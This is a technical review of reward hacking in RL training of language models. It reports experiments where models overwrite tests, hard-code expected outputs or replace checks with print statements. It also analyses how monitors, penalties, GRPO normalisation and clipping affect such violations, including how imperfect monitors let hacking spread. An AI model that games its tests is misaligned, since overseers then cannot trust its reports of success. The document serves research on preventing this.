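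### Removing hacks from training, or penalising them

In other versions of the experiment, the loophole stayed open but a monitor flagged hacks during training. One monitor used the real tests and was always right. When the researchers subtracted 3 points from each flagged answer, leaving it with the same 0.5 as an ordinary wrong answer, the trained models hacked about 0% of the time. When they excluded flagged answers from the update, the final hacking rate was 0.9%. Both groups of models also solved more held-out problems than the models trained with the loophole closed, which surprised the researchers.

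Under screening, attempted hacks kept increasing even though no successful hack contributed to an update. The researchers attribute this to correlated behaviour that remains after screening removes the hacks. Counting rollouts suggests a more specific mechanism. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it overwrites the tests, a success scores 1, and the baseline is 0.2. Suppose also that of 100 rollouts that overwrite the tests, 20 are correct, 70 are wrong but pass the model's own tests, and 10 fail even those.

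The 20 correct rollouts each have an advantage of +0.8, for a total of +16, and the 10 failures each have −0.2, for a total of −2. If the 70 hacks counted as failures, they would add −14 and bring the total to zero. Screening deletes them, which leaves overwriting with a total of +14. Rollouts that leave the tests alone keep all their failures, so their total is zero. Training therefore reinforces overwriting, even though overwriting does not help the model solve anything. A penalty that scores a hack the same as a wrong answer prevents this by keeping the 70 hacks in the total as failures. The experiment did not isolate this mechanism, but it is consistent with attempted hacks rising little or not at all under the penalty.

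A penalty works less well when the monitor misses some hacks. The researchers reversed 10% of the perfect monitor's labels. A hack then earned 0.5 points nine times out of ten and 3.5 points otherwise, for an average of 0.8. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, that is still more than the 0.5 points for a wrong answer. Hacking grew rapidly in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate across the three was 15%. Raising the penalty to 4 points would cut the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also punish honest code more severely whenever the monitor flagged it by mistake.

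The team tried two more realistic monitors: a probe, which is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a second language model acting as a judge. Penalties kept hacking low with both monitors. With screening, hacking rose sharply in one run with the probe and in two of three with the judge. Across all the monitors, the hacking rate passed 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Finally, the team tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer uses a system prompt that encourages the hack during training, then removes it afterwards. This gave modest protection, and the results varied a lot between runs.

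### Why take-off is hard to time

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs, most of them with this loophole, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. The starting rate alone did not determine that step, since some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach 50% than models that hacked less often. Using more rollouts per prompt or putting easy problems first could make a model reach 50% sooner.

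Sampling more rollouts per group should make an overwrite easier to discover. If each rollout has a 0.09% chance of containing one, a group of 16 contains at least one about 1.4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 5.6%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the order of problems matters because, when the hard problems are left until late, there are few correct answers at that stage to compete with the hack.

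Overwriting also began to rise sharply at different times in repeated runs with identical settings. When the researchers used the median of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. Chance matters a lot early on, because one or two lucky overwrites can noticeably raise a very low rate, and growth speeds up as the rate rises. The researchers also fitted a simulator to ten runs of a smaller model, and its error was lower, at 11.3%. Unlike the single-logit model, the simulator tracks how success on one problem changes behaviour on others.

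The same collection contains a second loophole, in which the prompt shows some example tests and an answer that passes only those still earns the full reward. Before training, most of the answers that passed the examples without solving the problem were incorrect programs, and few had the expected outputs written into the code. Yet hard-coded answers eventually dominated training, probably because hard-coding passes the examples reliably, whereas an incorrect program passes them only by luck. Hard-coding therefore had the larger $\Delta$, even though it was less common before training.

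### When usefulness changes during training

So far $\Delta$ has been constant, but it depends on how well the current model does with and without the violation. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, permission to rewrite the test function on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Unlike Qwen 3 4B, these models tried it in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step. But their own solutions failed the new tests they wrote, so the attempts earned little reward, and within about ten steps the models had largely gone back to solving the problems honestly. After about 25 steps, they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements, which always pass, and this version became dominant. The pattern appeared in all five repeated runs of both models.

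A common violation that did not raise the reward therefore declined, while a version that did raise it became more common. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing output looks like. The growth formula allows a simpler explanation, that the print version was useful all along but started out rare. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Whether a hack takes over depends partly on how hard the honest task is. When Wu and Tang replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and the hack never took over. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still ended up hacking. Easier problems raise $q_0$, the success rate without the violation, so they leave less for the violation to add. In another test, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and hacking took over sooner when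 the limit was lower. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also found that including easier problems can reduce hacking.

A shrinking $\Delta$ can't be the whole explanation. In another set of Prime Intellect's runs, the model earned a weighted sum of a visible reward for following writing instructions and a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The hidden reward was the same however hard the instructions were, so the single-logit formula predicts the same growth in every run. But "silver" reached 50% after 38 steps when the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy, after 47 when they were trivially easy, and after 77 when the model could steadily improve at them. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between the two rewards for a limited learning signal.

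### Useful but rarely tried

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes the group's difficulty in producing reward hacking to study. The group used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem had a flawed scoring program and a hint from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. The group trained Qwen 3 8B and 14B in many ways, including with several attempts per problem and with different mixes of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one example run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the "hacks" it counted were genuine but faulty attempts at a solution that passed weak tests.

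The exploits earned reward without a correct solution, and the models learned to use them when instructed to look for them. With the ordinary prompt, they tried the exploits too rarely to learn them. Further experiments by EleutherAI measured models' ability to find exploits separately from their inclination to use them. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) could each find about 35% of 13 new exploits when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. If both models went through outcome-rewarded training, GPT-OSS would start with a much larger $p_0$.

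The smaller Qwen 3 4B learned to overwrite tests reliably in an experiment where one short trick worked on all 992 problems, so a success on any of them could strengthen the behaviour on the rest. In EleutherAI's experiment, each of the 26 exploits covered about 29 problems, and the model had to work out each exploit from a hint. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another, but they can learn to. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on a separate coding benchmark rose from 3% to 17% during reinforcement learning, which followed fine-tuning on synthetic data.

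Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any hack, however rare, but that rarer hacks take longer. That holds if training can go on indefinitely, but a real run has a fixed number of rollouts, which was 51,200 in the Qwen 3 4B experiment. At a constant rate of 0.09%, that many rollouts would contain about 46 overwrites, enough to start the growth. A violation with a starting rate of one in a million would have only a 5% chance of appearing at all, unless other learning made it more common first.

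A developer could in principle check a training run in advance by comparing each violation's starting rate with the planned number of rollouts. EleutherAI tried to estimate very low exploit rates in GPT-OSS 20B as supervised fine-tuning gradually taught it to hack. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were too low by factors ranging from hundreds to about 100,000.

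They were too low because most early exploits did not come from reasoning about exploits. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that never used a word such as "cheat" or "bypass", and they looked like accidents. At a later checkpoint, this was true of 16.7% of 192 exploits. These models learned from examples rather than rewards, so reinforcement learning may proceed differently. But an outcome reward does not depend on whether a violation was deliberate, so an accidental shortcut that passes the tests is enough to start the growth.

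## What baselines and group sampling change

The baseline does not change the average update, so a developer could in principle subtract any number from the reward, or none. However, the choice affects how far an incidental habit can drift. With group sampling, some tasks also produce no update, and if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, a success on one task can count for more than a success on another.

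### From no baseline to a learned one

For an incidental violation, the reward doesn't depend on the choice, so the average squared push is $p(1-p)$ times the average squared advantage. With a fixed baseline $b$ and a success rate $\mu$, the average squared advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2] = \mu(1-\mu) + (\mu-b)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the reward, which no fixed baseline can remove. The second is the extra noise from using a baseline other than the success rate.

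| Baseline | Average push | Average squared advantage, task solved 90% of the time | Same, task solved 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | unchanged | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| constant 0.5 | unchanged | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| true success rate | unchanged | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| mean of a group of 8 | multiplied by 7/8 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| mean of the other 7 | unchanged | 0.103 | 0.103 |

On the task that the agent solves 90% of the time, subtracting the success rate from the reward cuts the second moment tenfold. The typical drift of an incidental habit falls by a factor of about 3.2, and a real effect needs a tenth as many rollouts to exceed that drift. On the task that the agent solves 10% of the time, subtracting the success rate helps little because most rewards are already zero, and a constant baseline of 0.5 is worse than none. Scoring successes +1 and failures −1 with no baseline in effect uses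 this constant, because subtracting 0.5 from the usual rewards of 1 and 0 and doubling the results gives the same scores.

Training without a baseline works worst on tasks that the agent always solves. Every rollout scores 1, so every rollout reinforces whatever it contains. The updates that raise and lower the logit of an incidental edit cancel on average, but each one still moves the logit even though there is nothing to learn. With the group mean as the baseline, the logit doesn't change because every rollout's reward equals the mean.

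The group mean is a slightly flawed baseline because it includes the rollout's own reward, which may depend on whether the agent violated the rule. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(1-1/G)$ times the result of subtracting the other rollouts' mean reward. The other rollouts' rewards don't depend on this rollout's choice, so the average push becomes $(1-1/G)\,p(1-p)\Delta$. That is half the full push in pairs and about 94% of it in groups of 16. The factor is the same for every prompt, so a larger step size makes up for it.

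A learned value function can reduce noise further because it predicts success from each context. The agent that reproduces the bug first in half of its rollouts succeeds in 70% of those and 30% of the others. With a constant baseline of 0.5, the average squared advantage at later steps is 0.25. A value function that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 lowers this to 0.21. Even an inaccurate value function leaves the average update unchanged, provided that it makes its prediction before the agent chooses and the algorithm compares that prediction with the actual final reward.

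PPO often relaxes the second condition. It usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which, as Shen and colleagues explain, mixes the actual reward with the critic's predictions at later steps, in proportions set by a parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ only the final reward counts, and errors in the critic add noise but no bias. At $\lambda = 0$ the credit for an action is the change in the critic's prediction from just before the action to just after, plus any immediate reward. Suppose the prediction rises by five percentage points whenever the agent switches on debug logging, because rollouts with logging succeed more often overall. At $\lambda = 0$ PPO would reinforce this incidental edit as strongly as a violation that really raised success by five points, until further training corrected the critic. This error can't occur in GRPO, which has no critic.

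### A baseline that is wrong for later steps

Mishra and colleagues argue that the group mean makes GRPO biased in multi-turn tasks. The group mean estimates the value of the starting context, but the advantage of a later step should be measured from the context the agent has reached. In their formula, the bias at step $h$ is the sum of the rewards received before that step, plus the value of the current context, minus the value of the starting context. They conclude that the bias grows linearly with $h$.

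The result is a biased estimate of one step's advantage, but the average gradient is unbiased because every term in the formula is fixed before the agent chooses at step $h$. Suppose the agent has just reproduced the bug, so its chance of success is 0.7, while the baseline is still 0.5. The estimated advantage is then 0.2 too high on average, whatever the agent does next. The agent switches on logging 60% of the time, which adds $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.048$ to the push towards logging. It leaves logging off the other 40% of the time, which adds $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.048$ to the push away, so the two cancel. Shen and colleagues prove that, in general, past rewards contribute nothing to the expected gradient and removing them changes only the variance of the gradient estimate.

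The drawback is therefore added noise. In this example, the average squared advantage is 0.25 instead of 0.21. With a single 0-or-1 reward at the end, both values lie between 0 and 1, so the offset can't exceed 1 however long the rollout is. The offset can grow linearly with rollout length only if there are rewards at intermediate steps, and the noise could then become a serious problem.

### How a baseline can affect where training ends

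An unbiased gradient is right on average for the current model, but each update also changes what the model samples next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this feedback can make the choice of baseline matter even when the variance is the same. They studied bandits, which are problems with a single choice among options that give different rewards. In one, the rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner initially chose the best option less than 1% of the time. They compared two baselines with equal gradient variance, one 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline and one 0.5 below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, but some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the option worth 0.7.

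A high baseline makes most advantages negative, which pushes the learner towards options it hasn't just tried. With a low baseline, most advantages are positive, so the learner tends to repeat whatever it has just tried, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. In a two-option problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of their runs ended on the worse option, depending on the step size. They also proved that in one three-option problem the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong option, while a noisier baseline always leads to the right one.

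*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains this by how quickly a learner rules out alternatives. If a learner without a baseline picks the same option $t$ times in a row, the probability of picking any other falls exponentially with $t$, so there is a real chance that it never tries the others again. When the baseline is the current expected reward, the advantage of a dominant option shrinks towards zero, and the probability of the alternatives falls no faster than about $1/t$. This is slow enough that the learner eventually tries every option again, though it can take a long time. In a simulation with 20 options and very noisy rewards, the learner initially chose an option worth about 0.95 in 88% of cases, and it took about eight million updates to move to the best option, worth about 0.97.

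By the same mechanism, training with a low baseline could entrench a harmless logging edit that an agent happened to make several times early on. It could also entrench honest work and keep the agent from ever finding a useful violation. But these proofs concern small problems and the natural gradient, which gives rare choices much larger updates than the ordinary policy gradient does. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that the learner converges to the better of two options, although in experiments a negative baseline could keep it near the worse one for a long time. The results are a good reason to train with a baseline, but they are not evidence that GRPO, whose baseline follows the success rate, settles on the wrong habits.

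### Groups that all succeed or all fail

If the agent solves a task with probability $\mu$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts is uniform, meaning that all succeed or all fail, is $\mu^G + (1-\mu)^G$. For a task solved 98% of the time, 85% of groups of eight would be uniform. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that the open model Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. Using the measured success rates, they found that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would be uniform. The model solved 7.2% of the problems in every attempt and 4.0% in none. The uniform share tends to rise as a model improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance, reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training.

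When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the group produces no gradient, so a violation on a task that the agent always solves is neither reinforced nor unlearned. If all sixteen repairs succeed, the update is zero whether two or fourteen of them contain the logging edit.

The same is true if the agent always succeeds because it always turns off strict date checking. That violation may be very useful, but nothing on this task now pushes the agent back towards compliance. Even if other training later teaches the agent to repair the parser honestly, every rollout will still earn the same reward, so the habit of turning off the check can remain. An explicit penalty could change this by giving violating rollouts a lower reward than complying ones, as long as the agent still sometimes complies.

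Uniform groups do not weaken the average push on a useful violation beyond the factor $(1-1/G)$, which already accounts for them. On a task solved 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight are uniform, and the remaining third produce all of the push.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses those remaining groups separately. In this example, a mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at least 1/8, and about 0.15 on average, although the true success rate is 0.05. Correct answers to hard prompts therefore get less credit than they would with the true rate as the baseline, and incorrect answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues propose reweighting to correct this. They also state that the mean is unbiased when uniform groups are included in the average.

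### Dividing by the standard deviation

If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

These advantages are the finite-group form of weights that Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived as a function of the success rate. In a group of 16 with one success, the success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. With eight successes and eight failures, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. With 15 successes and one failure, the failure gets −3.87.

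Even an advantage of 3.87 doesn't make an incidental violation more or less likely on average. In its context, the choice to violate is independent of every reward in the group, including the rollout's own. Any advantage computed only from those rewards therefore has the same average for violating and complying, so their effects on the probability of violating cancel on average. This holds whether the method subtracts the group mean or the leave-one-out mean, divides by the standard deviation, or discards groups based on their rewards. It doesn't hold for weights that depend on the length of a rollout, because an edit adds tokens.

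For a useful violation, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for a mixed group is the average gradient of the successful rollouts minus that of the failed ones, all multiplied by the standard deviation. For the single logit, this difference is the share of successes that contain the violation minus the share of failures that contain it. Without the division, the difference is multiplied by the square of the standard deviation instead.

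In two example tasks, the agent violates the same rule in 5% of rollouts and succeeds in 95% of those. On the hard task, it succeeds only 2% of the time when it complies, so 71% of successes contain the violation, compared with 0.3% of failures. On the easy task, it succeeds 90% of the time when it complies, so 5.3% of successes and 2.6% of failures contain the violation. The table also includes a medium task. In the column without division, the baseline is the true success rate or the leave-one-out mean.

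| Success rate when complying | Δ | Push without division | Push with division, large groups | Push with division, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.93 | 0.044 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.008 | 0.0055 |

In large groups, the push is about 22 times as strong on the hard task as on the easy one, so violations get the most credit where honest success is rarest. The main reason is that the violation raises the success rate much more on the hard task. Even without the division, the push is about 19 times as strong. The division matters more between the hard and medium tasks, where it raises the ratio from 1.9 to 3.7.

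Small groups limit the effect. The standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by between 2 and about 3. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured this multiplier in five GRPO runs with groups of eight. In mixed groups, it averaged 2.84 on prompts classified as unlearnable and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of 17%.

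### Rare successes that come from guessing

In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) object to the large weight on rare successes. A model can reach the right answer by reasoning or by guessing, and a lone success gets a credit of 3.87 either way. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing would produce four correct answers in 16 on average. Wang and colleagues use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the credit that comes from guessing, and argue that it teaches models to guess.

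That conclusion needs a further condition, because training makes guessing more common only when a guess succeeds more often than the model's reasoning. Suppose a model guesses half the time and is right in 25% of those cases, while its reasoning is right in 40%. Some guesses get a large positive advantage, but the many wrong guesses outweigh them, and the average push on guessing, after division by the standard deviation, is about −0.08. If a weak model attempts a hard question and its reasoning is right only 20% of the time, guessing becomes more common. The larger weights then speed up a change that the reward already favours.

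Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure $-k/(G-k)$, so the advantages still sum to zero. These are GRPO's advantages multiplied by $\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, which is positive and the same for the whole group. Within a group, a correct guess therefore still gets the same credit as a correct answer reached by reasoning. Compared with GRPO, SignBalance gives less weight to groups with few successes and more to groups with many.

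In large groups, SignBalance would give the useful violation in the table an average push of about 0.047 on the hard task, 0.045 on the medium one and 0.024 on the easy one. The push on the hard task would be only about twice the push on the easy task, instead of 22 times. But the push on the easy task would triple, so the method would redistribute credit for violations without removing it.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 7,500 competition mathematics problems with 16 rollouts per question. Across eight benchmarks, SignBalance averaged 36.6%, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO. The gains were largest on tests with few possible answers. The score rose from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT-Math and from 29.5% to 35.4% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. It fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500, where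 the model must write out its own answer.

A larger, three-billion-parameter model averaged 43.8% on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 42.8% with GRPO. Wang and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter search agent, which looks up information over several turns before it answers. It averaged 37.8% on six question-answering tests, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, whose set-up it followed.

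The gains on individual tests are less certain than they look. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, so the test probably had 64 questions, which would make the improvement four questions. Wang and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks. However, their training curves show that the advantage over GRPO lasted for hundreds of steps on three of the multiple-choice tests.

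The mathematics experiments also do not directly test the proposed mechanism. The small model's training problems were not multiple-choice. In 56% of them, the answer came from a limited set, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, but a random guess would be right less than 5% of the time on nearly all of these. Guessing should therefore have contributed little to the training signal. The results suggest that group weights can affect what a model learns, but the experiments did not measure rule violations.

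One intermediate version of the method gave every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group, which amounts to a constant baseline. It averaged 35.1%, slightly above GRPO, but scored only 51.8% on MATH-500. Restoring the zero total raised the average to 36.6%.

### Dropping the division, or discarding uniform groups

Dr. GRPO, the variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, omits the division, so the average push on a useful violation is again proportional to $p(1-p)\Delta$, as in the third column of the table. The violation still gets more credit on the hard task, but only in proportion to how much it helps.

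Bay and Yearick estimated how GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards affects training on Big-Math. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supply 24.7% of the total gradient under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. With groups of eight, the figures are 17.0% and 14.3%. They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit for success. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. The simulation included only one way to succeed. If a real agent succeeds on its hardest tasks mainly by breaking a rule, the extra weight GRPO gives those tasks would also make it learn to break the rule faster.

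DAPO keeps the division but discards uniform groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. This does not change how much one task counts relative to another, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing in ordinary GRPO. The effect resembles using a larger batch, since every group in the update is now informative. When the ByteDance team added this step to an otherwise complete system, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%. A useful violation may likewise become more frequent in fewer updates, though each update uses more rollouts.

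Resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed would instead make the average push per group of eight about three times as strong on a task solved 5% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) also gives harder prompts more rollouts, on the grounds that DAPO's fixed group size favours problems of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling but amplifies the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts, the opposite of what SignBalance does. Such methods make sense if rare successes come from good reasoning. But on the hard task in the table, 71% of the successes came from the violation, so these methods would strengthen the violation too.

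### Larger groups or more prompts

DAPO's training run used 512 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts per step. A developer could instead divide 8,192 rollouts into 4,096 pairs or 128 groups of 64, and the expected number of violations would be the same. If the agent overwrites the tests in 0.09% of rollouts, as Qwen 3 4B did before training, the expected number of overwrites is about seven. A larger group is more likely to contain an overwrite, but there are fewer groups.

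Without division by the standard deviation, group size mainly affects the baseline's accuracy. For a violation with a small effect, $N$ rollouts in groups of $G$ give the same signal-to-noise ratio as $N(1-1/G)$ rollouts with a known true success rate. In pairs, the 8,192 rollouts are equivalent to 4,096 rollouts with a known rate; in groups of eight, they are equivalent to 7,168; in groups of 16, to 7,680; and in groups of 64, to 8,064. Groups larger than about 16 improve the comparison little and reduce the number of prompts in each step.

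Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes the weight of a rare success depend on group size. If the agent can't solve a task honestly and the violation is so rare that a group almost never contains two, a successful violation is the only success in its group and has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$. This is 2.6 in groups of eight, 3.9 in groups of 16 and 7.9 in groups of 64. Moving from groups of 16 to groups of 64 roughly doubles the average push on the violation, even though the agent tries it no more often. The noise on that task grows in the same proportion, so the effect is like a larger step size for tasks on which success is rare. This extra weight shrinks as the violation becomes common enough to appear several times in a group.

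Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for GRPO's average update to reach 95% of its large-group value. A task solved half the time needs 11 rollouts, and a task solved 5% of the time needs 69. With the common group size of eight, the update for the harder task reaches only 54% of that value. A developer who raises the group size $G$ so that the model learns more from hard problems will also strengthen any violation that succeeds on them, unless the scoring program can distinguish those successes from legitimate ones.

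## Where clipping, length weighting and reused samples break the cancellation

The pushes toward and away from an incidental violation cancel because the agent samples each choice from its current probabilities and the update weights both options equally. In practice, training systems often make several updates from one batch of rollouts and restrict how far those updates can move a token's probability. They sometimes also divide a rollout's credit by its length. Each of these practices can make training favour or discourage a habit that has no effect on success.

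### A limit that stops rare tokens first

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often collect a large batch and make several updates from it. By the second update, the model has already changed from the one that wrote the rollouts. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the importance ratio $r$, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. They also clip the ratio. With advantage $A$, each token contributes

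$$\min\{rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\}$$

to the objective, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Other tokens' updates can still carry the probability past either limit.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, illustrate the upper limit with tokens that start at 2% and 85%. The table adds two more starting points and shows how far the single logit must move to reach each limit.

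| Probability when sampled | Upper limit | Logit change needed | Lower limit | Logit change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | +0.19 | 1.6% | −0.23 |
| 10% | 12% | +0.20 | 8% | −0.25 |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 85% | 102%, so never reached | none | 68% | −0.98 |

Suppose the agent edited `settings.toml` in 10% of rollouts when the batch was generated, and updates since then have raised the rate to 13%, which is above the clipping limit. Violating rollouts that succeeded no longer contribute to the update, but those that failed still do. Complying rollouts are within their own limits, and their contributions still average to zero. If the baseline is the success rate $\mu$, the average push on the edit is $-p(1-p)\mu(1-\mu)$. With a success rate of 60%, this is as strong as if the edit lowered success by 24 percentage points. If the rate had instead fallen below 8%, clipping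 would remove the violating rollouts that failed, and the push would be positive. Clipping therefore pulls the rate back towards the range between the limits.

Over many batches, these two pulls do not quite balance. The upper limit for a rare option is closer than the lower one, so a logit that drifts equally in both directions crosses the upper limit more often. On average, clipping therefore makes the rare option rarer. If the agent edits the file in 90% of rollouts, complying is the rare option, so clipping makes the incidental violation slightly more common.

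Raising the upper limit can reverse this. With that limit at 28%, the value DAPO suggested, the logit of an option that starts at 10% probability has to rise by 0.28 to reach the upper limit but fall by only 0.25 to reach the lower one. As long as the logit seldom reaches either limit, the bias now favours the rare option. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effects of the two limits by analysing random rewards. It finds that the lower limit raises entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, and that the upper limit reduces it.

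Training with real rewards shows a similar pattern. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems. Entropy fell steadily and test accuracy stayed poor when both clipping limits were 20%, but with a higher upper limit, entropy rose and accuracy improved a lot.

### Coin-flip rewards

The reward is as uninformative about an incidental violation as a coin flip would be. In experiments that replace the whole reward with a coin flip, the reward is uninformative about every behaviour.

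Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with a reward that was 1 with probability 0.5 regardless of the answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also produced large gains, but a reward that was always zero produced none. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse.

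Shao and colleagues attribute the gains at least partly to clipping. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right about 61% of the time, and answers without it roughly 30%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. On this account, clipping strengthens the model's existing habits, which raises accuracy only if those habits go with correct answers. Clipping would therefore also make a common incidental violation more frequent and tend to make a rare one rarer.

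*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved performance but random rewards did not. The paper also reports that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format, since the untrained model already scored higher without it.

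Shao and colleagues' results on another competition, the AIME, fit this account. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. But on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards not based on the true answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Contamination explains where the extra correct answers could come from, but not why the model recalls them more often when the reward ignores correctness. Recall is also a habit with no effect on a random reward, so clipping, drift or some other mechanism must still strengthen it. Contamination can't be used to predict whether an incidental violation will grow, but it does make test accuracy a poor measure of that growth.

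In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward training and found the clipping bias too small to matter. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They propose that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. Without clipping, a Llama model that had been trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy in 100 steps, though its gradients exploded around step 150.

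The factor of 17 compares average sizes, but the larger part averages to zero under random rewards, so a much smaller part could still outgrow it over time if it always pointed in the same direction. Whether it does depends on how often the violation's probability goes past a limit. For the edit that starts at 10%, with a success rate of 60%, if its probability is above the upper limit 0.1% of the time and never below the lower one, the bias is equivalent to a $\Delta$ of −0.00024. It would take about 46 million rollouts for that bias to exceed random drift. If the probability were above the limit 10% of the time, it would take about 4,600.

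The measured 0.1% is an average over all tokens, including many that a language model predicts with near certainty. The rate could be much higher where the model chooses between breaking a rule and following it, but Chen and colleagues did not report the rate for individual choices.

They did find that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. So although they reject clipping as the reason for the accuracy gains, their results are compatible with clipping making common habits more common. Their analysis of a choice between two options predicts that, without clipping, chance alone makes the model's choices more varied on average if the rarer option starts below about 18%. A violation that the agent commits 90% of the time would therefore tend to become slightly less common without clipping.

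Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Math 7B model with RLOO and REBEL, which they describe as following an unbiased gradient. Random rewards left the model's performance unchanged. The researchers attribute the changes seen under PPO and GRPO to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. This supports the idea that a biased update can strengthen a habit, but switching algorithms changes several things at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of clipping.

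The arithmetic experiments by Mao and colleagues suggest that large gains do not require clipping. The researchers made only one update from each group of rollouts, so the importance ratios should have stayed close to 1 and clipping should have had little or no effect. The problems were newly generated, so memorised answers probably do not explain the gains, although the model had trained on similar problems.

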